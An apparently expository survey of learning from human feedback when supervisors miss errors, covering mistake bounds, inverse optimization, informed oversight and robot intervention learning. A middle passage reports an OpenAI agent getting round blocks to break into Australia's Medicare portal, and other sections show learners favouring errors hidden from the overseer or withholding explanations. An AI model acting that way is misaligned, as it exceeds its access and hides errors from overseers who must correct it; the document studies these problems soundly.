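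These objections take up the human's time, and with the ellipsoid algorithm they can also bring back real errors, even though the agent loses little in each task. Each cut narrows the ellipse in the direction of the cut and widens it across that direction, by factors of 0.67 and 1.15 when there are two features. Three false alarms about shade therefore widen the range for blocking by a factor of 1.54, which more than cancels the narrowing from one genuine correction about blocking. An adversary that keeps raising three false alarms for each genuine correction can make the agent err about blocking indefinitely. A learner that remembered all its earlier cuts, and not just the latest ellipse, would avoid this widening.

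A wrong demonstration is more serious, because it can remove θ*. Suppose the agent in the parking example, with its estimate still at (0, 0), comes to a partly shaded space that partly blocks a neighbour. The space has the features (0.4, 0.6), and a small parking fee makes the task reward R = (0, −0.1). The agent values the space at −0.06 and drives on. This is correct, because the true value is 0.2 − 0.48 − 0.06 = −0.34. But a human who can't see the neighbour values the space at 0.2 − 0.06 = 0.14, so driving on appears to waste that much. This is more than the tolerance, so the human objects and takes the space.

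The agent now keeps only the candidates for which 0.4 times the reward for shade plus 0.6 times the reward for blocking is at least 0. For θ* this sum is −0.28, so the cut removes the true value, and the new ellipse doesn't contain it either. The centre moves to about (0.26, 0.39), so the agent now estimates that the human likes blocking other cars. From then on it takes the space and loses 0.34 each time, and the human is satisfied with the choice.

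Unlike the overlooking judge, this human can raise false alarms. Someone who can't see what is wrong with the agent's choice will often fail to see what is wrong with their own. The overlooking judge is a better model of a person who knows what to do but isn't paying attention.

### A correct answer after every task

An inattentive person who knows what to do can compensate for missed errors by giving a demonstration after every task, whether or not anything seemed wrong. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows that a learner can then bound its errors even if nobody reports them. In its "mistake-unaware" protocol, the learner answers a series of questions, and a demonstrator gives a correct answer after each one. A question may have many correct answers, so the learner isn't necessarily wrong when its answer differs from the demonstrator's.

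The learner starts with a list of N candidate reward functions, each of which marks every possible answer as right or wrong. One of them is the true reward function. Each candidate begins with a weight of 1, and for every question the learner does the following:

1. Give the answer with the most weight behind it, that is, the one for which the candidates marking it right have the largest total weight.
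2. Look at the demonstrated answer and drop every candidate that marks it wrong.
3. Double the weight of every remaining candidate that marks the learner's own answer wrong.

The doubling may seem odd, since the learner doesn't know whether its answer was wrong. But it can never increase the total weight. The learner chose the answer with the most weight behind it, so the candidates that approve only of this answer weigh at least as much as those that approve only of the demonstrated one. The learner drops the former and doubles the latter. Meanwhile the true reward function always survives, because it approves of every demonstration, and its weight doubles whenever the learner errs. After M errors its weight is 2^M. This can't exceed the total weight, which started at N, so

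M ≤ log₂ N

With 1,000 candidates, the learner makes at most nine errors. If it took a majority vote among the surviving candidates without the doubling, it could make hundreds. Joshi and colleagues construct cases in which this majority vote makes nearly half as many errors as there are candidates.

Demonstrations alone never show that an answer is wrong, which can mislead a learner. In an example from Joshi and colleagues, one candidate accepts only the answer 0 and the other accepts both 0 and 1. If only 0 is right, every demonstration is a 0, so both candidates fit no matter how many demonstrations the learner sees. A learner that adopts any candidate that fits may pick the second and answer 1 to every new question. The weighted vote answers 0, because both candidates accept it.

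The same rule would work for repeated inverse reinforcement learning if the human demonstrated an optimal policy after every task. A "question" is then a task, and an answer is correct if its loss is within the tolerance. Suppose there are ten features, and the private reward for each is one of 21 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. There are 21¹⁰ (about 17 trillion) candidates, so the learner makes at most 43 errors, whether or not anyone notices them. The ellipsoid bound for ten features is 1,217 errors with a tolerance of 0.05, and it holds only if the human notices every error. However, the learner would have to update the weights of all the candidates after each task, and the human would have to give a demonstration every time. Feeding all these demonstrations to the ellipsoid algorithm would not work, because many would come after acceptable behaviour and act like false alarms.

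Kleinberg, Peale and Reingold (2026), in *Mistake-Bounded Language Generation*, apply the weighted vote to a learner that must produce new strings of an unknown language, where a language is any infinite set of strings. After each attempt the learner sees another valid string but never finds out whether its own was valid. With N candidate languages it makes at most log₂ N errors, rounded down, and for some sets of N languages no learner can guarantee fewer. Kleinberg and colleagues prove this lower bound with an adversary that divides the remaining languages into two halves at each step, waits for the learner to produce a string from one half, and reveals a string from the other. With eight languages, the adversary can force three errors.

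The method also extends to an infinite list of languages. If the true language is the i-th on the list, the learner makes at most 3 · log₂ i + 0.7 errors, or about 30 for the thousandth language.

A learner that makes few errors may still make them late. Kleinberg and colleagues describe two languages that have n strings in common. The learner can safely produce shared strings until they run out, and then it must guess which language is the true one. It makes at most one error, but if n is a million, that error may come after a million valid strings. For endless lists, they prove that no learner can achieve both the logarithmic bound on the number of errors and the best known guarantee on when the last error happens. A supervisor who wants to know when to stop watching therefore needs a different guarantee from one who wants few errors in total.

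### When the demonstrations are wrong too

All this depends on correct demonstrations. A person on the phone may miss where the agent parks and still park considerately in their own demonstration. But the human behind the wall will block the neighbour too, in every demonstration.

Joshi and colleagues also prove a bound for demonstrators who are not always right. They use rewards between 0 and 1, and their learner reduces the weight of a candidate that a demonstration contradicts instead of dropping it. With one choice of step size,

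learner's total loss ≤ 2 × demonstrator's total loss + 2 · log₂ N

A demonstrator who makes occasional mistakes does limited harm. But if the demonstrator loses something in every task, the first term grows with the number of tasks, and the learner may lose up to about twice as much as the demonstrator.

Operations researchers have studied a closely related problem called online inverse linear optimization. A person repeatedly picks the best option from a changing set, according to hidden weights on n features. Before each choice, the learner estimates the weights and recommends an option, and afterwards it sees what the person chose. This is the repeated setting with a demonstration on every task. The researchers measure regret, which is the sum of all losses, rather than the number of errors above a tolerance.

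*Online Inverse Linear Optimization* (Sakaue, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2025) gives a method whose regret after T rounds is at most of the order of n · ln T when the person always chooses optimally. Earlier methods achieved the same bound, but their computation per round grew with the number of past rounds. The new method avoids this growth by updating its estimate after each choice without revisiting earlier ones. No method can guarantee regret below the order of n, since the person may reveal only one weight at a time.

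If the person sometimes chooses badly, let D be the total value that the person's choices give up. Sakaue and colleagues then obtain a regret of at most the order of

n · ln T + √(D · n · ln T)

The learner doesn't need to know D beforehand. It runs several copies of the method with different step sizes and gives more weight to those that do well. The second term is proportional to the square root of D, so it only doubles when the bad choosing that D measures quadruples.

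But this regret compares the learner with what the person did, not with the best option. Sakaue and colleagues say so plainly: if the choices have nothing to do with the hidden weights, no learner can promise to come close to the best options. The full loss is

loss against the best options = regret + D

In the parking example, the human behind the wall takes the tight space in all one thousand demonstrations, so D is 400. An agent that copies this human has zero regret but still loses 400. Regret doesn't count errors that the human would have made too, much as the count of mistakes in repeated inverse reinforcement learning leaves out errors that the human doesn't notice.

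Oki and Sakaue (2026), in *Finite and Corruption-Robust Regret Bounds in Online Inverse Linear Optimization*, try to detect the bad choices. They restrict the options to M-convex sets, such as all the ways to choose three items out of ten, where checking single swaps is enough to tell whether a choice is optimal. If the person chose item a when b could have taken its place, then a must be worth more to them than b. The learner draws an arrow from a to b and never again ranks b above a.

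There are d! ways to rank d items. Oki and Sakaue's learner takes the centre of gravity of all the weights that agree with the arrows so far, and each wrong recommendation removes at least 37 per cent of what is left. For ten items, this allows at most 32 wrong recommendations, however many rounds there are. In general, the regret is at most of the order of d log d. An earlier bound was also independent of the number of rounds but grew exponentially with the number of features, though it did not need M-convex sets.

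A bad choice adds a false arrow. If the person's true order is 1, 2, 3 and a slip puts 3 above 2, the learner may not detect the error at first. When a later choice puts 2 above 3, the arrows form a cycle, which shows that at least one of the choices was wrong. The learner can't determine which, so it deletes all the arrows and starts again. It restarts at most once per bad choice. With C bad choices, its regret is at most of the order of (C + 1) · d · log d, and it doesn't need C as an input.

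Oki and Sakaue count the person's bad choices (C), whereas Sakaue and colleagues add up how far those choices fall short (D). If a thousand choices each fall short by 0.001, C is 1,000 but D is only 1. The older bound, from Sakaue and colleagues, therefore suits a person who is often slightly wrong, while Oki and Sakaue's newer bound suits someone who is rarely wrong but may be badly wrong.

Detection by cycles works only if the human's choices contradict each other. The human behind the wall always prefers the tight space to driving on, so all 1,000 rounds produce the same arrow. No cycle forms, and the learner never restarts. C is 1,000, and the bound allows an error in every task.

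## Whether an unnoticed error is the learner's mistake

The human behind the wall loses 0.4 in each of a thousand tasks but never objects, so by the standard Amin and colleagues suggest, the agent has made no mistakes. There is much to say for and against this standard.

### The case for leaving it out

The agent acts on a person's behalf, and its stated aim is to avoid surprising that person by doing worse than they would have. The human behind the wall would have taken the same space, so an agent that takes it has behaved as a faithful stand-in would.

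It is also hard to see who other than the human could set the standard. The private reward θ* belongs to the human, and no outside authority knows how much someone values shade. An observer who tells a contented person that they have just lost 0.4 seems to claim to know that person's wishes better than they do. If someone can't taste the difference between two coffees, an agent that buys the cheaper one has hardly wronged them.

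A learner cannot act on information it never received. If the human reacts the same way whether blocking a neighbour is good or bad, every algorithm does badly in one of the two cases. Calling the resulting errors the learner's mistakes blames it for a failure that no learner could avoid in both cases.

Amin and colleagues count mistakes because they want to minimise the number of demonstrations the human has to give. The human gives one demonstration for each counted mistake and none for an unnoticed error, so a count of the human's work should leave unnoticed errors out. This argument seems sound, but it covers only the human's workload, not how well the agent serves the human.

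### The case for counting it

By definition, a loss exists whether or not anyone notices it. Amin and colleagues write that the concerns of their paper would be solved if the agent knew θ*. Those concerns would remain if the human merely felt satisfied.

They also intend θ* to include the human's safety concerns and lasting aims, such as staying solvent and obeying the law. Harm to these often becomes apparent only later. Suppose an agent fills in a tax return and claims a deduction the human isn't entitled to. The human, pleased with the refund, signs the return without noticing the error and hears from the tax office three years later. Some of the harm may also fall on other people. The driver of the boxed-in car notices the problem at once, but only the human can object in this protocol.

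People who learn of a loss later may object then, which raises the count of mistakes even though the agent has done nothing new. The agent can still use a late objection by returning to the old task and proposing what it would do there under its present estimate. If the proposal is still an error, the human's demonstration cuts the ellipsoid through its centre as usual. If not, the agent has nothing left to correct in that task. Either way, the human has borne the losses in the meantime.

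A lack of information cannot excuse the errors that go unnoticed, because Amin and colleagues count other errors that the agent lacked the information to avoid. When the agent boxes in a neighbour for the first time and in plain view, it has no information about the value of courtesy, yet they count that error. They even count the errors that their adversary forces on every possible learner, so their count does not measure blame.

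The agent has some information that the human lacks. In the model, it knows the starting positions and where each action leads, so it can calculate that the neighbour will be unable to leave. But it doesn't know that the human would mind, and the human doesn't know that it is happening. Together they know enough to prevent the error, but it continues because the agent can't tell the human what it is about to do.

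### Four meanings of "mistake"

Part of the disagreement comes from the different meanings of "mistake". It can mean a surprise, which the human notices and objects to (a counted mistake), or a true loss above ε (an error). It can mean an avoidable error, where the feedback so far and the learner's knowledge of the task were enough to find a policy within the tolerance. It can also mean something the human would object to if told what the agent did.

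In the parking example, boxing in the neighbour has a loss of 0.31, and the tolerance is 0.05. The four meanings then apply as follows:

| What happens | Human objects | Loss above ε | Avoidable | Human would object if informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent boxes in a neighbour again after a correction, in plain view | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent does so for the first time, in plain view | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
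| Agent does so for the first time, behind a wall | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent does so again after a correction, behind a wall | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent does so in plain view, and the human does not mind | No | No | No | No |
| Agent parks crookedly for the first time, at a loss of 0.06, and the human sees everything but thinks it is fine | No | Yes | No | No |

The remark on supervision would excuse the agent in the third, fourth and sixth rows, which have little in common. It is most persuasive for the crooked car, where the human has all the facts and misjudges the loss by a hundredth. It is least persuasive when the human has already corrected the agent for the same thing. The agent then only had to copy the demonstration, and the wall does nothing to excuse it. (The 2017 algorithm would not repeat the error in this task, but another learner might.)

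The last column also needs care, because people who know the outcome may judge the agent by its luck. Suppose the agent parks considerately under a healthy tree and a branch falls on the car. The human may well object, although the expected loss from parking there was tiny. To find out whether the agent made an error, one would have to tell the human what the agent did and what it could have foreseen, without mentioning that the branch fell.

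### Not knowing and not minding

The remark on supervision is about policies that are suboptimal by the human's own reward function, so it concerns someone who would mind that the neighbour is stuck but doesn't know. Another person might know and not mind, perhaps because the neighbour is away for a month. This person's private reward for boxing the neighbour in is 0, so the quick policy is worth 1 and the careful one 0.81. The quick policy is therefore the best one, and there is no error to overlook.

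The coffee drinker who can't taste the difference also belongs in this category. Much of the remark's appeal probably comes from cases like this one, in which the person has lost nothing, but it does not apply to those cases.

A person who misses an error and a person who doesn't mind it may both stay silent, so the agent cannot tell them apart by watching. If it told both of them about the error, only the person who minds would object. A third person notices the error and minds it, but says nothing because objecting would require giving a demonstration. More information would not change this person's response, but an easier way to object might.

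### An objection that came weeks later

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. According to SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026), it opened public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. Early on 19 June, Australian time, it found a way to run commands on the Medicare server through the public interface. It read parts of internal program files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file.

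OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began looking only after its agents had hacked into Hugging Face, a US technology firm, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). It told the Australian government on 10 September by emailing an inbox for public tip-offs. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI attributed the delay after the discovery to "validating and investigating the facts".

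For up to 54 days nobody objected, because nobody knew. If only noticed errors count as mistakes, the agent had made no mistake until August, when its earlier actions became one even though it had done nothing further. Once people were informed, they objected. OpenAI said that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the situation unacceptable.

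Albanese also said that blocks on the site were telling the agent "no" and that it found a way round them. If so, the agent did receive relevant feedback, though from a server rather than its supervisors, and the error was arguably avoidable.

The size of the loss is less clear. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles described the impact as relatively minor, but also called the incident "utterly unacceptable". His two judgements are consistent if almost no unauthorised entry is tolerable, whatever the intruder reads.

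Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company was now reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 and would report breaches immediately. According to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*, an Australian government review has since recommended compulsory incident reporting within fixed deadlines and a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm their models cause. The test for that offence resembles avoidability, applied to the company instead of the learner.

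### Keeping a count and training on it

The harm in leaving unnoticed errors out of the mistake count depends on what people use the count for. In the 2017 work, the count appears in the theorem about the algorithm, but the algorithm uses its estimate of θ* to choose policies, not the count. It therefore gains nothing from being unobserved. If it blocks a neighbour behind a wall, it does so because its estimate of θ* is wrong, and it would also do so where the human could see.

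A learner trained to minimise objections does gain from errors the human misses. Suppose the car can also drive one step further and park behind a wall, where it boxes in a different neighbour. This earns a task reward of 0.9, compared with 1 for the quick policy in plain view and 0.81 for the careful one. If each objection subtracts 1 point from the learner's score, it scores 0 for boxing in the neighbour in plain view, 0.81 for parking carefully and 0.9 for boxing in the neighbour behind the wall, so it parks behind the wall. Nobody counts this as a mistake, but its true value is 0.45, so the loss is 0.36, which is more than for the quick policy in plain view.

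After the human corrects the 2017 algorithm for boxing in the neighbour in plain view, it assigns a value of about 0.57 to the hidden space and 1.05 to careful parking, so it parks carefully. From then on, it serves the human better than the other learner does, even though it has one counted mistake and the other learner has none.

A way of counting mistakes can become an objective without any change to the algorithm. If a developer tries ten learners and keeps the one that drew the fewest objections, the selection favours learners whose errors are hard to see, even if none of the ten was trained on objections. The remark on supervision is fairly harmless as a convention for stating a theorem, but using it to choose or train agents rewards those whose errors go unnoticed.

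### Approval after long consideration

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, have looked for a standard based on human judgement that doesn't depend on what a human happens to notice. In 2014 Paul Christiano proposed the approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly its overseer would rate each possible action "if he considered it at length" and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

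Because the rating is hypothetical, Arthur gains nothing when Hugh isn't watching, but he may gain when Hugh misunderstands. In the case of the wall, Hugh's rating depends on what considering an action at length involves. He disapproves if he walks round the wall to look, but still approves if he only thinks harder about what he already knows. Christiano worries that very long reflection might change a person's priorities, and suggests relying on what Hugh would say after a few hours at his desk under normal conditions. Hugh would not walk round the wall during those hours, so he would still approve.

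Christiano accepts that such an agent is limited by its overseer, because Arthur makes a decision only if it looks good to both him and Hugh. But he thinks the arrangement fails gracefully. If Hugh is apathetic and rates actions superficially, Arthur will work half-heartedly, and Hugh will soon notice unless he has approved actions that conceal the problem. That is plausible when poor work leads to visibly poor results, but less reassuring for errors that nobody would normally come across, such as the break-in at the Medicare portal.

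Critics of the proposal objected that if Arthur searched through a great many actions, he might find one whose description would persuade Hugh to approve of almost anything. Christiano answered that Hugh should ideally be smarter than whatever process generates the actions, but conceded that even a simple process will find actions that Hugh misjudges if it searches long enough.

One of his examples also bears on the claim by Amin and colleagues that a yes-or-no signal is enough. Arthur can drive over a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing, or he can take a detour. He believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to any other, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. But if the loss is 1 for an unnecessary detour and 1,000 for a collapse, the expected loss is 10 for crossing and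 only 0.99 for the detour. An agent that tried to minimise its number of mistakes would also cross, even with a perfect judge, because it would count a wasted detour and a collapse equally. Ratings on a scale avoid this problem if Hugh gives a safe detour nearly full marks. The 2017 algorithm avoids it by using the yes-or-no signal to learn the reward function and then weighing the sizes of the rewards.

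### An overseer who knows what the agent knows

Approval is a good standard only if the overseer can understand what the agent did. Christiano calls this the informed oversight problem. In his example, an overseer wants to train an AI system to create original art but can't distinguish it from plagiarism. The system may have the information that it copied a picture, while the overseer can't tell from the result. Similarly, the parking agent has information about the neighbour that the human lacks.

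*Informed oversight*, a short summary of the problem, describes the requirement using two agents. Agent A produces an action y, and agent B gives it a score B(y). The score should be a good estimate of the action's true value, U(y), even from the perspective of A, who may know more than B. One way to achieve this is to let B see A's thought processes as well as the action, but then B must understand something about how A's mind works.

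A simpler remedy is to give a low rating to any action the overseer doesn't understand. But nearly every action has some consequences the overseer doesn't foresee, so it is hard to say which actions count as understood. People also approve of many things because similar things have worked before, and an agent that couldn't get approval this way would be much less useful.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders looked for a remedy that works even if the overseer rarely catches anything. He suggests making the penalty inversely proportional to the probability of detection, and quotes Jeremy Bentham's rule that a punishment must become larger as it becomes less certain. Suppose boxing in the neighbour earns 1. To make the expected reward negative, the penalty must exceed 10 if the human notices one case in ten, and 1,000 if the human notices one in a thousand.

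The penalty may deter an agent that can calculate expected rewards, but one that learns only from experience has a 37 per cent chance of meeting no penalty in its first thousand attempts. A false alarm would also bring the same penalty as a genuine detection. The human behind the wall has no chance of noticing, so no penalty is large enough in that case. The scheme also assumes that the agent knows which actions are forbidden, which it has yet to find out in repeated inverse reinforcement learning.

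The agent could instead tell the overseer what it did. Christiano has raised the possibility of training an agent to explain each action, and rewarding it for the overseer's rating plus a measure of how informative the explanation is. Saunders points out in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that a good explanation sometimes lowers the rating. Suppose the human rates the quick parking at 1 when unaware of the neighbour and at 0.5 when told, and rates the careful parking at 0.81. If a full explanation earns a bonus of 0.1, the agent gets 0.91 for parking carefully and explaining itself, but 1 for boxing in the neighbour and not explaining. With a bonus above 0.19, the agent gets more for parking carefully and explaining. To set the bonus high enough, the overseer needs some idea of how much the agent could gain by leaving things out.

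## Robots that learn from human interventions and from their absence

A person supervising a robot doesn't always need an explanation from it, because they can watch it move and take the controls when they dislike what they see. The timing of an intervention shows that something was wrong, and the human's steering shows what to do instead. Researchers have disagreed about what the robot should learn when the human doesn't intervene.

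### Learning only from the takeover

The simplest way to teach a robot by example is behavioural cloning, in which the robot learns to copy a recording of a human doing the task. Small inaccuracies carry the robot into situations the human never encountered, where it has no examples to follow and makes larger errors. DAgger, a method from 2011, addresses this by letting the robot act during training while the human supplies the correct action for every situation it reaches. At each step, either the robot's action or the human's takes effect, chosen at random with weighted odds. This makes a car, for example, difficult to steer, because it responds to the human only some of the time, and people tend to overcorrect.

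Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, leave the switching to the human. The robot drives until the human judges that it has entered an unsafe situation. The human then takes over, steers back to safety and returns control. The robot adds to its training examples only

(what the robot observes, what the human does) for each step at which the human has control

and trains on these together with all earlier examples.

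Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car weaving between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. Behavioural cloning, DAgger and the new method all started from the same 10,000 examples, and each collected up to 2,000 more per round for five rounds. In a real car with simulated obstacles, the new method had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger collided once and left the road once, while behavioural cloning collided once and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues warn that these test drives were too short for firm conclusions, but the new method also learned faster and more steadily in simulation.

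Like the ellipsoid algorithm, this learner ignores silence, so an overlooked error adds nothing to its training data. Kelly and colleagues assume that the human sees more than the robot does, whereas the human behind the wall sees less. They note that their method does not suit tasks in which the human can't quickly recognise and react to danger.

The researchers also looked for a warning sign that doesn't depend on the human's attention. Their robot consists of several neural networks, and the more their chosen actions differ, the greater the robot's "doubt". The researchers recorded the doubt at each takeover and averaged the last quarter of these records to get a threshold. In simulation, cars that started in situations with doubt below the threshold had one-twelfth the collision rate of cars that started above it. Such a threshold might one day trigger a handover when the human fails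 to take over. But because it is calculated from the human's takeovers, it would probably be too high if the human habitually reacts late, after doubt has risen.

### Treating silence as approval

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, argue that a learner can also use the time when the human does nothing. They assume that the human has a private standard for which actions are good enough and never misjudges an action against it, so the human stays silent as long as the robot meets the standard and takes over as soon as it doesn't.

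Their robot estimates a cost Q(s, a) for taking action a in state s, and always picks the action with the lowest cost. Each run puts three kinds of constraint on these estimates, where B is a fixed threshold:

- For actions that the robot took without prompting an intervention, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- For the robot's last few actions before a takeover, Q(s, a) > B.
- For each action a of the human during a takeover, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every alternative a′.

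The learner adjusts its estimates to violate these constraints as little as possible over all runs so far. If it used only the constraint on the human's own actions, it would learn from the same evidence as HG-DAgger. Spencer and colleagues prove that such a learner may become good at recovering from bad states and still be arbitrarily bad at avoiding them.

They had a human supervise a car one-tenth of normal size as it learned to take a sharp corner. HG-DAgger needed 560 steps of driving to stop colliding, 223 of them by the human, while the new method needed 1,120 steps, 311 of them by the human. However, the HG-DAgger car weaved. Its steering had a jerkiness of 0.0217, compared with 0.0135 for the new method and 0.0114 for the human. Its examples consisted largely of abrupt recoveries, whereas the other car had also learned from the smooth stretches in which nobody intervened. In this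 test, then, silence improved the car's style but not the speed at which it learned to avoid walls. (In simulation, the new method learned faster than all its competitors.)

An overlooked error does more harm here than in HG-DAgger, because the learner records it as good enough. Suppose the robot makes the same error 100 times and the human misses 60 of them. The learner then has 60 constraints that put the cost below B and 40 that put it above, so it violates the fewest by accepting the error. (For training, Spencer and colleagues replace the count of violations with a smoother penalty, which would pull the estimate to the boundary.)

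A late reaction can have the same effect. In the car experiments, the learner marked the last 15 steps before a takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. If the car chose a bad line five metres before the human took over, the learner would record that choice as good enough.

Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily a simulated supervisor intervened. A very strict supervisor did much of the driving, and the car saw too few of its own errors. A very passive one rarely intervened, and the car failed to learn. Spencer and colleagues say their approach works when the expert is consistent, and they leave less consistent experts to later research.

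### How much silence is worth

Suppose that a share g of the robot's actions are good and that the human misses errors at rate m but never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an action is good, given that the human stayed silent, is

P(good | silence) = g / (g + (1 − g) · m)

If 80 per cent of actions are good, silence raises the probability that an action is good to 93 per cent at a miss rate of 0.3, but only to 82 per cent at a miss rate of 0.9. Of the 200 errors in 1,000 actions, a learner that treats silence as approval would accept 60 at the lower miss rate and 180 at the higher one.

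The reliability of silence as a sign of approval also depends on the share of actions that are good. Once the robot has improved to the point where 99 per cent of its actions are good, an action that draws no intervention is good 99.1 per cent of the time, even if the supervisor misses 90 per cent of the bad ones. The learner is then rarely wrong to treat silence as approval, but without a supervisor it could assume that every action was good and still be right 99 per cent of the time.

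Researchers had already met this problem with people who train an agent by praise and reprimand, and whose silence can mean approval or disapproval depending on their habits. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, model such a trainer with three numbers. The trainer misjudges an action with probability e, stays silent with probability μ₊ after an action that seems right, and stays silent with probability μ₋ after one that seems wrong. Therefore

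P(silence | good) = (1 − e) · μ₊ + e · μ₋

P(silence | bad) = e · μ₊ + (1 − e) · μ₋

The table applies Bayes' rule to two trainers of this kind and to the overlooking judge, assuming that 80 per cent of actions are good. Both trainers misjudge one action in five. The trainer who mostly rewards has μ₊ = 0.1 and μ₋ = 0.9, and the one who mostly punishes has μ₊ = 0.9 and μ₋ = 0.1.

| Human | Silent after a good action | Silent after a bad action | Probability of a good action after silence |
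|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect judge | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Misses 30% of errors | 100% | 30% | 93% |
| Misses 90% of errors | 100% | 90% | 82% |
| Mostly rewards | 26% | 74% | 58% |
| Mostly punishes | 74% | 26% | 92% |

In 227 training sessions with volunteers, Loftin and colleagues found that the trainer mostly rewarded in 125, both rewarded and punished in 93, mostly punished in 6, and hardly reacted in 3. A supervisor who can only take over from a robot cannot praise it, and so has to teach mostly by punishment, as trainers did in 6 of these sessions.

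A learner can try to work out a trainer's habits. In *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* (2014), Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues had volunteers teach an animated dog to chase rats that approached a field from twelve points. Once explicit feedback had shown which way to run for some points, the learner could compare how often the trainer stayed silent after right and wrong moves there, and use this to interpret other silences. It learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for a learner that assumed the trainer would nearly always respond.

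This method in effect estimates a miss rate, but assumes the same rate applies everywhere. If the trainer has a blind spot, the learner will interpret silence there using what it inferred from errors the trainer does recognise.

### Predicting when a person will take over

In these models the human reacts to what the agent has just done. A robot's supervisor often has to act sooner. If a robot arm is moving quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a worktop, one has to grab the controls before the jar falls. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, therefore assume that the human decides whether to intervene without seeing the robot's next action, on the basis of a mental model, which is the human's own idea of what the robot will do. They put the probability of an intervention at

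Φ(value of the human's action − expected value of the robot's action − c)

The human calculates the expected value from the mental model. The number c is the effort of intervening, and Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability. Φ is 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers. If the jar is plastic, less is at stake, so the difference between the two values is smaller and the human is less likely to intervene.

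Suppose the human's action would be better than the robot's by 1.0, and c is 0.5. A human who correctly predicts the robot's action intervenes with probability Φ(0.5), or 0.69. A human who wrongly expects the robot to act as well as they would sees no advantage in taking over, and intervenes with probability Φ(−0.5), or 0.31. The mistaken expectation raises the probability of missing this error from 0.31 to 0.69, even though the human is watching just as closely.

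The formula does not include the action the robot actually takes. Silence is direct evidence only of what the human expected, and it is informative about the robot's action only if that expectation was roughly right.

The learner knows neither the human's values nor the mental model. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume that the human picks actions with probabilities proportional to exp(value), so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference between the logarithms of their probabilities. This lets them do without values altogether. One neural network, the policy π, gives the probability that the human would choose each action, and also controls the robot. A second network, π̂, represents the mental model. The predicted probability of an intervention is then the average, over actions a drawn from π, of

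Φ(average over a′ drawn from π̂ of [ln π(a) − ln π(a′)] − c)

For robots with continuous movements, the researchers train both networks on every recorded step, whether or not the human intervened, using two equally weighted penalties. The first penalizes the formula's errors in predicting whether the human would take over, and is used to adjust both networks. The second adjusts only the policy, penalizing it for giving low probability to what the human did during takeovers.

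Suppose the policy gives action A a probability of 0.73 and action B the rest, and according to the mental model the human is sure that the robot will do B. With c at 0.5, the formula predicts an intervention with probability 0.59, but the human stays silent. Training can reduce this mismatch by changing the policy to favour B more. If the policy comes to rate A and B equally, the predicted probability of intervention falls to 0.31. Training can also change the mental model, and if the human is now modelled as expecting A, the probability falls to 0.24. The first change implies that B is acceptable, and the second that the human never expected B. Because silence alone is not enough to determine which is right, the starting point of the mental model matters. Before the human study, Korkmaz and Bıyık showed each participant three runs of the robot and gave the mental model the same runs to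 start from.

In four simulated tasks, the method did at least as well as every competitor after 15 episodes. The competitors included HG-DAgger and two methods that copy the robot's own actions from periods when the human did not intervene, giving them less or more weight by fixed rules. However, the simulated humans intervened according to the same formula that the learner assumed, which gave the method an advantage. A test with a real robot arm and a real person is therefore more persuasive. The arm had to push an eight-sided block through a matching hole. After four rounds of three runs each, the method succeeded 80 per cent of the time, while the competing methods hardly improved.

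Korkmaz and Bıyık then asked ten people to supervise the same task, without telling them how often to intervene. The participants were in control about 30 to 40 per cent of the time. The formula predicted their interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds or always guessing that nobody would intervene. Most participants rated the method's effectiveness and speed of adaptation as adequate. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that they assume people have an accurate mental model of the robot, and that their formula accounts only for the present moment, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers.

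### When people really step in

The second weakness turns out to be important. In *Q-OIL*, Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026) recorded eight people, all familiar with controlling robots remotely, as each supervised a simulated arm learning three tasks. This gave 24 training runs with about 200,000 steps. They also trained a reference policy for each task and used its value function V* to judge how promising each situation was and how good each action was.

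People seemed to take over in response to a lack of progress over several steps rather than a single bad action. The robot's individual actions were about as good at the moment of a takeover as at other times, but the value of its situation had usually levelled off or fallen in the steps before. *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation* (2020) had described a similar habit, in which people tend to step in when the robot struggles to enter a bottleneck in the task and hand back control once it is through.

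The finding may partly reflect the set-up. Teegavarapu and colleagues write that participants intervened when they judged the robot's behaviour "unsuccessful or making insufficient progress", but the participants may have been told to do this.

The researchers turned the pattern into a rule. The probability of a takeover is

α if V*(now) − V*(k steps ago) < δ, and β otherwise

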